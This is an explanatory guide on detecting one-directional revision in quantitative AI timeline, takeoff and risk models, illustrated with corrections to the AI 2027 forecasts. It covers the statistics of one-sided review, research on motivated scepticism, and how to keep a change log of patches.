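# How to detect one-directional revision when experts correct quantitative AI risk models

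## What one-directional revision is and which models it affects

A quantitative AI risk model is a set of equations that turns numerical assumptions about AI into a forecast, such as the year in which AI systems will take over the work of programmers, or the chance that they will cause a catastrophe. The revision of a published model is one-directional when all or nearly all of the corrections, whether made or only proposed, move the forecast the same way. This may mean that the model was wrong in that direction. It may also mean that the people checking it looked for errors that skewed the forecast one way and neglected errors that skewed it the other way.

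### Inside a model

A quantitative model calculates an answer, its output, from a set of numbers called parameters. For example, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 research note from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has eight parameters. Its output is the date at which AI does 99% of AI research and development. The parameters include the yearly gain in the efficiency of algorithms (fivefold), the growth of computing power, and the share of AI research tasks that AI could already do in January 2026 (between a quarter and a half). The equations link the parameters in a feedback loop. If AI does half of the tasks, human researchers can put twice the effort into each remaining one, so research goes faster, the software improves, and the better software takes over more tasks.

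Thomas Kwa, who wrote the note, calls the parameter values "basically educated guesses" and gives most of them as ranges. Kwa turns these ranges into a forecast using Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each parameter from its range and calculates the resulting date. This produces a distribution of dates. The median, 2032 in Kwa's forecast, is the date by which half of the runs have reached the milestone. The mode is the most common date.

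The median and mode can differ by years, because a milestone cannot arrive before today but can easily arrive decades late, and model runs with late arrivals raise the median without changing the mode. AI 2027, a scenario that a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, showed something close to its authors' modal year. When the group released a new model that December, several newspapers compared the old mode with the new model's central date and reported a delay. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the group replied that its medians had been later than 2027 all along. When the scenario came out, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for human-level general AI was 2028, and Eli Lifland's was 2031. Part of the reported delay therefore came from switching statistics. A third figure also circulates, the date from one run with every parameter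 set to its own median, and it can differ considerably from the median of all the runs. Anyone who counts revisions has to use the same one of these three figures throughout.

### Timelines, takeoff and the probability of catastrophe

A timeline model forecasts when AI will reach a stated level of ability. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project offered a version with only three parameters, based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2x at the time, that AI could fully replace a company's programmers at 20x, and that uplift minus one would double every five months. The model subtracts one because an uplift of 1x means no help. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derived from staff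 surveys at the AI company Anthropic, the same calculation gives November 2027.

In larger models, changing one parameter can shift the result much further. The AI Futures Project's full model has 33 parameters, one of which determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. The time horizon is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR found that changing this parameter alone could move the model's forecast for fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

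Takeoff models start where timeline models end, and forecast how fast AI will improve once it does much of AI research itself. The forecast depends most on whether each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before. In the takeoff model that accompanied AI 2027, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the previous one. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes that model's replacement, in which the median case has each doubling taking 1.2 times as long if better research judgement were the only thing driving progress. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings (a 32-fold gain) take about 17 months at the first ratio and about 45 at the second. The replacement also lets computing power grow, so its takeoffs are faster than the 1.2 ratio alone implies. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* is a website where visitors can enter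 their own parameters into a takeoff model by the researcher Tom Davidson and compare the result with a Monte Carlo analysis of 10,000 samples.

A risk-probability model estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe, often by multiplying the probabilities of several premises. The simplest kind multiplies three probabilities: that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that the misuse causes harm. If these are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the estimate is 1%. Raising the second to 0.4 doubles the estimate. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) multiplies conditional probabilities in the same way. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses a more elaborate model for cyberattacks and similar dangers. It multiplies the frequency of attempts, the probability that an attempt succeeds at every step, and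 the damage from a successful attempt. Experts give a most likely value and a confidence interval for each parameter.

All these models rely on judgement, the risk models most of all. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites a study in which a sceptical group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and a worried group put it at 25%, a 250-fold gap. Lohn attributes this gap much more to ignorance than to randomness. Suppose three faces of a die are visible, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is one third if the hidden faces resemble the visible ones, one sixth if only the known star counts, and two thirds if the hidden faces are all assumed to have stars. Looking at the visible faces again can't settle which answer is right. Reviewers of AI risk models are often in the same position, so they can change a parameter a lot without contradicting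 any data.

A review can depend heavily on one person's sense of what looks wrong. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports that, for the cyber models that apply the method of Murray and colleagues, a single expert checked each baseline model and suggested corrections, and a single expert reviewed all the estimates produced by language models to pick out implausible ones. There is no sign that this went badly, but an expert who finds high numbers harder to believe than low ones would suggest only corrections that lower the estimated risk, while believing the review was fair.

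### Patches and their direction

A patch is any change to a published model. Some patches fix bugs, where the code did not work as intended. The AI Futures Project found such a bug in how the AI 2027 timeline model filled in research speed-ups between the present and full coding automation. Other patches add new data. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added METR's measurements of three newly evaluated AI models. The same update also changed a judgement about the time horizon AI would need to replace a company's coders, a threshold nobody had measured before or after the change. Kokotajlo cut it from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6, one of the three new models, impressed him so much.

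The remaining kind is a structural change, meaning a new or different equation. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project began simulating the training run that a company needs before better algorithms yield a better AI, and takeoff in the model slowed somewhat. Structural changes can have large effects. Davidson's 2023 successor to the Bio Anchors forecast added a term for AI improving itself, and the median moved from 2053 to 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

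These kinds of correction are worth distinguishing because they leave different amounts of room for the reviewer's judgment. A bug is an error whichever way it moves the output, although someone still has to decide to look for it. A reviewer has far more freedom when revising a threshold that nobody can measure.

Plain words describe a patch's direction better than plus and minus signs. A patch to a timeline model moves the date earlier or later, a patch to a takeoff model makes takeoff faster or slower, and a patch to a risk-probability model makes the risk higher or lower. If a model has several outputs, one patch can have several directions, and each direction needs its own entry. In the August 2026 update, for example, the group's timelines got slightly shorter overall, while the patch for training runs made takeoff slower.

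These words describe only the output, and "sooner" does not necessarily mean riskier. An early arrival leaves less time to prepare, but in the December 2025 post Kokotajlo raised the possibility that a later arrival would bring an extremely fast takeoff, because companies would by then have accumulated vast amounts of computing power. (In the group's model, by contrast, early arrival and fast takeoff tend to go together, though Kokotajlo was unsure that this was right.) The same early date may also dismay someone who works on AI safety and delight someone who invests in AI companies, so an auditor who suspects bias has to ask which results were unwelcome to the particular people doing the checking.

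### What direction can reveal

Selective scrutiny means checking the parts of a model that give unwelcome results more closely than the parts that give welcome ones. It can happen without bad faith. In a footnote to its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that its members might have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when they chose parameter values.

The direction of a reviewer's patches is evidence of whether they searched evenly for errors in both directions. Suppose a timeline model contains ten errors of similar size, five that make the date too early and five that make it too late. A reviewer who searches evenly and finds 60% of each will produce three patches that push the date later and three that push it earlier. A second reviewer, who dislikes early dates, finds four of the errors that make the date too early but only one of the others,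 and so produces four patches that push the date later and one that pushes it earlier.

A fair reviewer can produce the same result if the model's errors are lopsided. If eight errors make the date too soon and two make it too late, a reviewer who finds half of each will make four corrections that move the date later and one that moves it sooner. Someone who saw only the directions of the corrections could not tell this reviewer from the biased reviewer of the balanced model. A one-sided run of corrections is evidence that most of the errors were in one direction, that the search favored one direction, or both, although luck is also quite possible with only five corrections. Other evidence is needed to distinguish these explanations.

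Revisions to real forecasts can all point the same way with little selective scrutiny. The main reasons that the AI Futures Project listed for its April 2026 update all favored earlier dates: a revised version of METR's time-horizon measurements, results for new models, a faster estimate of the current doubling time, and Kokotajlo's lower threshold. Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. Most of the change came from measurements that would have gone into the model whichever direction they pointed. The lowered threshold is more questionable, since a disappointing Opus 4.6 may not have led Kokotajlo to raise it.

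Forecasters revising their own predictions are a cleaner case, because no reviewer is involved. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon, at a 50% success rate, would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was already around 12 hours (confidence interval 5.3 to 66), and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged the forecast much too conservative. As the "again" indicates, the errors were repeatedly on the same side, because progress was faster than forecast. Something similar happened on a larger scale in November, when METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI accounted for a 1.7-fold acceleration. Even the most aggressive of their August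 forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by then. They moved their dates much earlier and began looking for what was wrong with the model.

Proposed corrections can also all point in the same direction. Replying to that update, Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected that METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research and does not show that superintelligence would soon follow, and that extra computing power for experiments probably explains much of the acceleration. Both objections support a later date for superintelligence. That alone does not count against them, since an essay arguing for a later date will naturally collect reasons for one, and Tadepalli had earlier published an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings. The shared direction would become a problem if the modellers adopted objections from such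 essays and nobody wrote essays arguing for an earlier date.

Several fields deal with this problem, and it has no settled name. Psychologists who study how people treat unwelcome evidence use the terms "motivated scepticism" and "disconfirmation bias". Economists test whether a forecaster's past revisions predict the next one, and some physicists hide results from themselves while they decide how to analyse their data. In online arguments about AI forecasts, people who think a strict standard is being applied to only one side usually call it an "isolated demand for rigor". In the LessWrong discussion of *analyzing a critique of the ai 2027 timeline forecasts*, one commenter criticised the critique's title as a play for status, and another called this an isolated demand for rigor, arguing that AI 2027 had played for status too.

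An accusation of one-directional revision is easy to make and hard to answer, but an audit makes it checkable. The auditor first records the direction and size of every patch, including the rejected ones, and then tests whether the directions are more uniform than chance would produce. If they are, the auditor tries to rule out other causes, above all that the model really was wrong in that direction. It makes sense to repair the review only after these checks. A team that skips them and looks for patches in the neglected direction to even up the count may spoil a model that only needed patches in the other direction.

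## How checking only unwelcome results biases a model

The errors in a model partly cancel one another. Suppose a timeline model overestimates how fast algorithms improve, which makes its forecast date two years too early, and underestimates how fast computing power grows, which makes the date two years too late. The two errors cancel, so the date is right by accident. A reviewer who finds the date implausibly early looks for the cause and fixes the mistake about algorithms. The correction is valid, but the forecast is now two years too late because the mistake about computing power remains.

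Most models contain more than two errors, and the bias from checking only unwelcome results grows with the number of errors instead of averaging out.

### A model with ten errors

Suppose a hypothetical timeline model has n parameters, each somewhat wrong. Each parameter's error shifts the model's date by a number of years drawn from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An error is therefore as likely to make the date too early as too late, and about two thirds of the errors shift it by less than a year. The errors are independent, and their effects add up.

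Before any review, the expected bias is zero, meaning that over many such models, the dates that are too early balance the dates that are too late. Each model is still wrong, and the usual measure of the size of the error is the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared error in the models' dates. With n independent one-year errors in each model, this is √n years, or 3.2 years when n is 10.

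Now a reviewer fixes every error that makes the date too early, and none that makes it too late. After the review, each parameter has an even chance of contributing no error or shifting the date later. The average shift per parameter is 1/√(2π), about 0.4 years, so the expected bias is n/√(2π), or 4.0 years for ten parameters. This bias arises even though all of the reviewer's patches, about five on average, are correct.

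The root-mean-square error also increases. The square of each leftover contribution averages 1/2, so each has a variance of 1/2 − 1/(2π), or 0.34, and the sum of all ten has a variance of 3.4. Adding the squared bias of 15.9 gives 19.3, so the root-mean-square error is √19.3, or 4.4 years, compared with 3.2 for the uncorrected model. If the reviewer had instead fixed a random half of the errors, the remaining five could still point in either direction, and the error would have fallen to √5, or 2.2 years, for the same amount of work.

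| Parameters | Average lateness after one-sided review (years) | Root-mean-square error, untouched | After one-sided review | After fixing a random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 8.0 | 4.5 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

The untouched model's error grows only with the square root of n, the number of parameters, because its errors partly cancel. The one-sided review removes the errors that would cancel the remaining ones, so the bias grows in proportion to n. Setting the two mean squared errors equal shows that the half-corrected model is worse once n exceeds π + 1, about 4.1, so it is worse with five or more equal parameters.

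The review makes a single model's date more accurate only if E, the total of the errors that make the date too early, is more than twice L, the total of those that make it too late. Before the review, the date is off by the difference between E and L. The review removes the errors in E, so afterwards the date is off by L. With ten parameters, E is more than twice L about one time in five.

### Which assumptions matter

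The most important assumption is that the errors are unbiased to begin with. Suppose each of the ten errors averages half a year too early, perhaps because one optimistic modeller chose all the values. The uncorrected date is then five years too early on average, and fixing only the errors that make it early cuts the root-mean-square error from 5.9 years to 2.4. But this takes about seven fixes, and seven chosen at random would do about as well. If the model is biased early by less than about 1.7 years in total, the one-sided review is worse than no review.

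The example also gives every parameter equal weight. In a real model a few parameters usually dominate, and the condition then depends on the effective number of parameters, which is the square of the sum of their standard deviations divided by the sum of the squared standard deviations. If one parameter has a standard deviation of ten years and nine others have one year each, the effective number is 3.3. That is below the threshold of 4.1, so even a one-sided review would help on average. If the dominant parameter's standard deviation is five years instead, the effective number is 5.8 and the review does harm. The AI Futures Project's model has 33 parameters, but its effective number may be much smaller, since a single parameter can move the model's date by 21 years.

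No reviewer finds every error on one side and none on the other. If the reviewer finds a share p of the errors that make the date early and a share q of those that make it late, the expected bias is (p − q) × n/√(2π). In the ten-parameter model, finding 60% of the errors that make the date early and 20% of those that make it late leaves the date 1.6 years too late on average. The root-mean-square error still falls from 3.2 years to 2.9, though finding 40% of each would have reduced it to 2.4. A mildly one-sided review can therefore make a forecast both more accurate and more biased, which is part of why the one-sidedness is hard to notice. With detection rates of 60% and 20%, the review would increase the root-mean-square error only if the model had at least 17 equal parameters.

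Errors in a risk-probability model multiply instead of adding, but the same calculation works on their logarithms. If six premises are each typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, a reviewer who corrects only those that are too high will typically leave the final risk too low by a factor of about 2.6.

### Stopping when the answer looks right

A reviewer can fix errors in both directions and still bias the model by choosing when to stop. *Physics 403*, BenZvi's university lecture course on statistics for physicists, lists this as "stopping bias".

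Suppose a model has ten errors, each of which shifts its forecast date by one year, and a coin toss decides whether each shift is earlier or later. The reviewer's hunch is two years later than the true date. The reviewer checks the parameters in random order, fixes every error regardless of direction, and stops as soon as the date is at least as late as the hunch. In 38% of cases, the model starts out that late and gets no review. In another 17%, the date reaches the hunch partway through and the review stops. In the remaining 45%, the date stays earlier than the hunch, so the reviewer checks all ten parameters and arrives at the correct date.

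The final date is therefore too late 55% of the time and never too early. On average, it is 1.6 years late. Because the patches go in both directions, someone reading them one at a time would not suspect a bias.

Programmers often look for bugs when a program outputs an absurd date and stop once the date looks sensible, although the code may contain just as many bugs as before. Modellers can do the same before publication, when outsiders don't see the versions they discard. Critics of the Bio Anchors forecast have suspected that its conclusion came before its analysis.

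### Do people really check this way?

The best-known experiment is in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979). The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about the death penalty and selected 48 with firm views, half in favor and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One study compared murder rates over time and the other compared them between neighboring states. The researchers varied which method went with which finding, so neither side always had the better method. For each study, the students read the result first, then the method and criticisms of it, and rated the study on a scale from −8 to 8.

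Supporters of the death penalty rated the study that found deterrence as better conducted than the study that found none, by 3.1 points, while opponents favored the study that found none by 1.8 points. Lord and his colleagues called this biased assimilation. They also reported that the mixed evidence drove the groups further apart, with supporters saying they had become more supportive (by 1.5 points) and opponents more opposed (by 1.7).

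Biased assimilation has replicated well. Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the experiment online with 118 people and found gaps of 3.2 and 2.8 points in ratings of how well the studies were conducted. The polarization finding has replicated less well. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to receive different amounts of evidence for or against deterrence, both camps moved toward the evidence. Other researchers measured attitudes before and after the reading, rather than asking people how much they had changed, and found no polarization by that measure. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, another re-examination, concluded that genuine polarization happens but is infrequent.

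The replicated finding is the one that matters for model review. A reviewer may update sensibly on each piece of evidence and still judge a method to be worse because its result was unwelcome. That judgment is enough to determine which parameters the reviewer rechecks.

Ditto and Lopez (1992), in *Motivated Skepticism*, studied how much information people want before they accept a conclusion. In one experiment, participants judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards that showed how he had done on a series of problems. They needed fewer cards to decide that he was unintelligent if they disliked him than if they liked him. In another, people used a strip of paper to test themselves for an invented enzyme deficiency. Those for whom the strip signalled bad news waited longer than the others before accepting the result and were more likely to repeat the test. Both groups had the same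 strip and differed only in when they considered the test finished, so their behaviour closely resembles that of the reviewer who stops at an acceptable date.

People also examine political and social arguments more critically when they disagree with them. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found in two experiments that people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, produced more refutations of them, and judged them weaker. In Taber and Lodge's *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, participants read arguments about affirmative action and gun control, argued against the ones they disagreed with, and accepted the others without challenge.

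None of these participants was checking a quantitative model, and a professional modeller has a reputation to lose, though how much that helps is uncertain. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) report in their review, *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, that incentives for accuracy reduce the bias somewhat, but that clinical psychologists making diagnoses have also favoured information that fits their views. They add that motivated reasoning seems most common where information is ambiguous. If so, a unit test should be fairly safe, and a threshold that nobody can measure should be at the most risk.

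People usually want their existing beliefs to be true, so it is hard to tell from any of these experiments whether desire or prior belief makes them critical. Hutmacher and colleagues discuss this problem in the same review and describe an experiment by Celniker and Ditto (2024) that measured both before asking people to rate the methods of an invented study. Some participants knew the study's results and others did not. Belief and desire each contributed. An auditor of AI models doesn't need to know which one influenced a reviewer, because the arithmetic of one-sided correction is the same either way. A reviewer who expects a late date but has no stake in the answer can produce the full four-year bias.

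### Errors that survive in published science

If researchers check unwelcome results more carefully, the mistakes left in their published work should lean towards the results they wanted. In *How Often Are Our Numbers Wrong?*, Rosenthal (1978) looked at experiments where observers' records could be compared with what had happened. Recording errors were rare, but roughly two thirds of them favored the observer's hypothesis, compared with the half expected by chance. Rosenthal used experiments that happened to be at hand, so the fraction may not hold for science generally.

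Much larger samples come from psychology journals. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect, and psychologists usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Papers normally print the statistics behind each p-value, so a computer can recalculate it. *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015) did this for 258,105 results from eight journals. About one in ten p-values didn't match the printed statistics, and in 1.4% of all results the mismatch changed whether the result counted as significant.

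Most of the serious errors made a nonsignificant result look significant. On recalculation, 1.56% of results reported as significant were not significant, and 0.97% of those reported as nonsignificant should have been significant. Because the journals print far more significant results than nonsignificant ones, these rates amount to about 3,100 false claims of significance and about 500 errors in the other direction.

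Nuijten and her colleagues offer three possible explanations: researchers may not double-check significant results, since these are what they expected; some may round p-values down on purpose; and journals may prefer papers whose accidental errors produced significance. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and the program could not identify which results the researchers had hoped for. *The (mis)reporting of statistical results in psychology journals* (2011) provides more evidence about researchers' expectations. In its smaller sample of 281 articles, about 15% contained at least one conclusion that recalculation overturned, and these errors were often in line with what the researchers expected. *The Search for Significance*, which covers 5,218 papers in experimental psychology, leans towards the explanation that authors, knowingly or not, use their freedom to choose thresholds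 and one-sided tests to their own advantage.

The direction of the errors is well established, and selective checking is one plausible cause among several. The same holds in physics. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) compared published error bars with later, better values. For 7% of 306 estimates of particle properties, the later value fell outside a range that should have missed it only 2% of the time. In seven other sets, of 14 to 40 estimates each, the share outside ran from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%. Over the decades, the recommended values of constants often moved outside the range that physicists had earlier thought safe.

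An error bar may be too narrow simply because nobody imagined the real source of error. Stopping bias better explains a related pattern, in which experiments from the same period agree with each other more than with the truth. Measurements of the speed of light made between 1935 and 1941 converged on a value 17 kilometres per second below the one accepted today. Experimenters would have searched for a fault in the apparatus if their result was far from the others, but would have had little reason to if it agreed. Similar equipment could also have produced similar errors, so the case suggests stopping bias but doesn't prove it. Worries like this are why some physicists hide their results from themselves during the analysis.

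### Isolated demands for rigor

In an argument about a forecast, selective scrutiny usually appears as a standard that sounds reasonable on its own. A critic objects that a parameter rests on a handful of data points, or that nobody has validated an equation, and may well be right. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, coined the phrase "isolated demands for rigor" in 2014 for standards that people forget when they judge claims they like.

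Kokotajlo cut the time horizon needed to replace a company's coders from three years to one, and no measurement supports either value. A reviewer who found the new value unwelcome could easily demand evidence only for that one and go back to three years, which would bias the model. Applying the same demand to both values is a reason to use a wide range that includes both.

One check is to write the objection as a general rule, without naming the parameter that prompted it, and then apply it to every parameter in the model. For example, the rule "No parameter may rest on a trend with fewer than ten data points" might exclude the fast growth in time horizons, but it might also exclude an assumed slowdown in the supply of computing power that was making the forecast date later. Sometimes the rule excludes nearly everything, which suggests that it is too strict for any forecast of this kind and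 that the critic would not have proposed it if they had liked the model's answer.

A modeller can also use the accusation of one-sidedness to avoid a valid correction. The modeller should fix a wrong parameter even if the critic would never have complained about an error in the other direction. But the critic's one-sidedness undermines any conclusion that the corrected model is more trustworthy overall, because the corrections removed errors in only one direction.

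### The case for checking surprises harder

Surprising results are more likely to be wrong, which is the best defence of checking only those results. Suppose 20 out of 100 models contain a serious bug. Only 5% of sound models give a date before 2030, but 40% of bugged ones do. Then 12 models will give a date before 2030, and 8 of them will be bugged. Only 12 of the 88 models with later dates will be bugged. A reviewer with time to check only one model should therefore pick one with an early date.

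Scientists openly demand strong evidence for some claims. Particle physicists accept a discovery only if chance alone would produce so large a signal less than about once in three million tries, a standard they adopted after earlier discoveries failed to hold up. People who interpret new evidence in light of what they already know can also end up further apart without being irrational. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that the pattern Lord and his colleagues reported is consistent with an unbiased evaluation of the evidence.

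The reviewer stops after checking all twelve of the surprising models and fixing eight bugs. Twelve bugs remain, all in models with unsurprising dates. Each decision about what to check was sensible, but if the repaired models mostly move later, anyone who now surveys the 100 models will find early dates rarer than they should be.

Within a single model the defence is weaker still, because a surprising total is little evidence about any particular parameter. If the reviewer of the model with ten errors is right and its date is four years too early, on average more than three of the ten errors still push the date later. If the reviewer fixes all the others and leaves these alone, the date ends up about 2.1 years too late. That is an improvement, but fixing all ten errors would have made the date correct. If the date was exactly right and the reviewer's expectation was wrong, the same procedure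 makes the date 3.8 years too late.

A surprising date is a good reason to review a model, but the surprise doesn't reliably indicate which errors to fix. The reviewer should therefore check the parameters that make the date later as carefully as those that make it earlier.

Selective checking can also lead to double counting when people cite the revised model as evidence. If a reviewer expected a late date and used that expectation to decide what to check, the expectation helped produce the model's late date. Citing the model as independent support for a late date then counts the expectation twice. A reviewer who trusts their own judgement more than the model can instead say so and publish a weighted average of the two. With equal weights, a model date of 2030 and a personal estimate of 2040 give 2035. A reader who disagrees with the personal estimate can remove it from the average, which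 isn't possible when the reviewer's expectation has determined which bugs remain in the code.

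## Recording every change with its direction and size

Detecting a one-sided review requires a record of what the reviewers changed and what they left alone. A change log is a table with one row for every proposed change, including the rejected ones. A model's code repository usually contains part of this record. It stores the accepted changes but not the rejected ones, and it seldom includes how far a change moved the forecast.

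### What goes into the log

An entry is the smallest change that a reader could accept while rejecting the others. A quarterly update that revises three parameters counts as three entries, unless some of the changes only make sense together. Two changes form a single entry, for example, when lowering one parameter requires raising another to keep the model consistent with past measurements.

Besides the date and the version of the model, each entry needs six columns:

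- kind of patch: a bug fix, new data, a new parameter value or a new equation
- proposer: who suggested it, and whether they belong to the modelling team
- trigger: what led that person to look there, such as a scheduled data release, a bounty, a failed prediction or a date that seemed absurd
- direction: earlier or later, faster or slower, higher or lower risk
- size: how far the patch moves the output
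- outcome: accepted, rejected, or overtaken by a later version

People often leave out the trigger, which records what prompted the change, although it is the most useful column for spotting selective scrutiny. Two people may fix the same bug, one because a routine test failed and the other because the predicted date looked too early. The second person's fix is a reason to suspect that bugs making the date too late are still in the code.

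A check that finds nothing wrong also gets a row, with the size of the change recorded as zero. Otherwise, a parameter that three people examined looks the same as one that nobody examined. Parameters that nobody has checked are listed below the table.

### Measuring the size of a patch

An auditor can measure a patch's effect by adding it alone to the old version, rerunning the model and noting how far the date moves, or by removing only that patch from the new version and rerunning the model. The two figures agree if the patches don't affect one another. Usually they differ, so the auditor should record both.

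For example, the AI Futures Project reported in April 2026 that Kokotajlo had lowered two important parameters at once. The doubling time of AI's time horizon fell from 5.5 months to 4, and the horizon needed to replace a company's coders fell from three years to one. As a much simpler version of the real model, suppose the present horizon is one hour and doubles at a constant pace. Reaching three working years, or 6,000 hours, takes 12.6 doublings, which is 69 months at 5.5 months each. With both changes, the wait falls to 44 months.

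| Patch | Months saved when added alone to the old version | Months lost when removed from the new version | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 | 18.8 | 16.4 | 17.6 |
| Required horizon from three years to one | 8.7 | 6.3 | 7.5 |

The two patches together save about 25 months, but their separate figures add up to 27.5 months in the first column and about 23 in the second. The totals differ because lowering the required horizon removes 1.6 doublings, which saves more time when each doubling takes 5.5 months than when it takes 4.

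With two patches, the averages always add up to the true total. With more than two, the auditor can use the Shapley value, which is each patch's effect averaged over every possible order of applying the patches. Ten patches would require running the model on 1,024 combinations, so if the model is slow, the auditor can use a random sample of orders.

The results of a Monte Carlo model also vary between runs, because each run draws new random values. An auditor should use the same random draws before and after a patch, because noise may otherwise hide a small effect. It also helps to record the probability of arrival by a fixed year as well as the median, since a patch that delays the median by years may still leave considerable probability on early dates.

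### The AI 2027 time-horizon model

AI 2027 came with two timeline models, and the published record of their corrections is unusually good. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) used the models to predict when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. This is an AI system that does coding tasks 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer and needs so little computing power that the company could run 30 copies for every research engineer on 5% of its total.

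The simpler of the two, the time-horizon model, starts from early 2025, when AI could complete 15-minute tasks with an 80% success rate. Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, with an 80% confidence interval from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic guessed a month and a half. Both assumed that the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. At 2,000 working hours a year, getting from 15 minutes to ten years takes about 16 doublings, or 73 months at a constant pace.

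Lifland gave a 45% chance to growth at a constant pace, 45% to accelerating growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 10% to slowing growth. With accelerating growth, the same 16 doublings take 37 months. The model adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough. It then shortens the total time because AI speeds up AI research, by a factor that rises from about 1.1 at the start to 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. Lifland's median date was August 2027.

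The effect of one patch to this model can depend heavily on another. Before accounting for any speed-up from AI research, cutting the required horizon from ten years to one shortens the forecast by 15 months if growth is constant, but by only about 3 months if growth is accelerating.

The second model began with a guess at when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. It then added estimated times for closing the gaps between those tasks and real work. Its median, again with Lifland's parameters, was 2028.

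### The critiques and the interpolation bug

The AI Futures Project advertised bounties for criticism of its work and paid $500 each to two critics of the timeline models. One of them, a computational physicist who writes as titotal, ran the time-horizon model backwards in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* to check it against the past. For 2022, the model gave a research speed-up of about 0.6, as if AI tools had slowed researchers down. Jurkovic's own estimate was that chatbots and coding assistants had made algorithmic progress 3 to 30% faster.

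The authors looked into this and found a bug in how the code interpolated the speed-up between its starting value of 1.1 and its final value of 8.5. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part above 1, which rises from 0.1 to 7.5. The geometric mean of those two numbers (the square root of their product) is 0.87, so the speed-up halfway to the superhuman coder should have been 1.87. The code instead interpolated the full figures, which gave 3.06, the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5. According to titotal, the code then averaged this figure with 1, because better software doesn't make computing power grow faster. Overall progress at the halfway point was therefore about 2.03 times the normal pace instead of 1.43. Fixing the bug alone moved the median about nine months later.

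Calling this a bug depends on what Lifland intended. The original write-up didn't specify the formula precisely enough to settle this, but the code stored each speed-up with 1 already subtracted, which fits Lifland's account. If Lifland had meant to use the published formula, the same edit would be logged as a new equation.

The same symptom could have led to a much larger patch. titotal calculated that matching the past while keeping the published formula would require a final speed-up of 1.17 instead of 8.5, which would remove nearly all the help from AI. In the second model, removing the speed-ups altogether delayed Lifland's median by four years. Either patch would have moved the date later, but by very different amounts, so the log should include the alternatives that the authors did not choose.

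The other critic, Peter Johnson, varied the starting horizon and found that the forecast hardly changed. When each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite by then wherever it starts. Johnson also objected that the model counted METR's recent data twice. It used the data as evidence that the trend was accelerating by itself, then separately added a speed-up from AI research that could have explained the same acceleration.

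Lifland first replied that the model was not insensitive, since the medians in Johnson's test ranged from 2027 to 2035. He later agreed that it behaved unreasonably when the starting horizon was very low. The group eventually concluded that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the present doubling time, because the model ties the ease of each doubling to how capable AI already is. On this view, the two changes count as a single entry, and Johnson's test made only the first.

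Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025 in response to feedback. The revision made the calculation of research speed-ups much more elaborate, with separate equations for the supply of researchers and the stock of past research, and titotal thought that this had made the forecast later. The revision also made two changes with opposite effects. Accelerating growth now began immediately in only about 25% of runs, which tends to make the date later, but it began eventually in about 90% of them, which tends to make it earlier. A log that recorded the May update as a single patch towards later dates would omit the change towards earlier ones.

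The corrections that followed from the two critiques, and a few small ones the forecasters thought of themselves, moved Lifland's median for a superhuman coder 27 months later, from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The bug fix accounts for 9 of those months if it is applied first. Some of the other corrections also changed how much AI speeds up research, so their effects overlap with the fix, and the remaining 18 months don't measure the combined size of the other corrections.

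### Rejected proposals and patches with no effect

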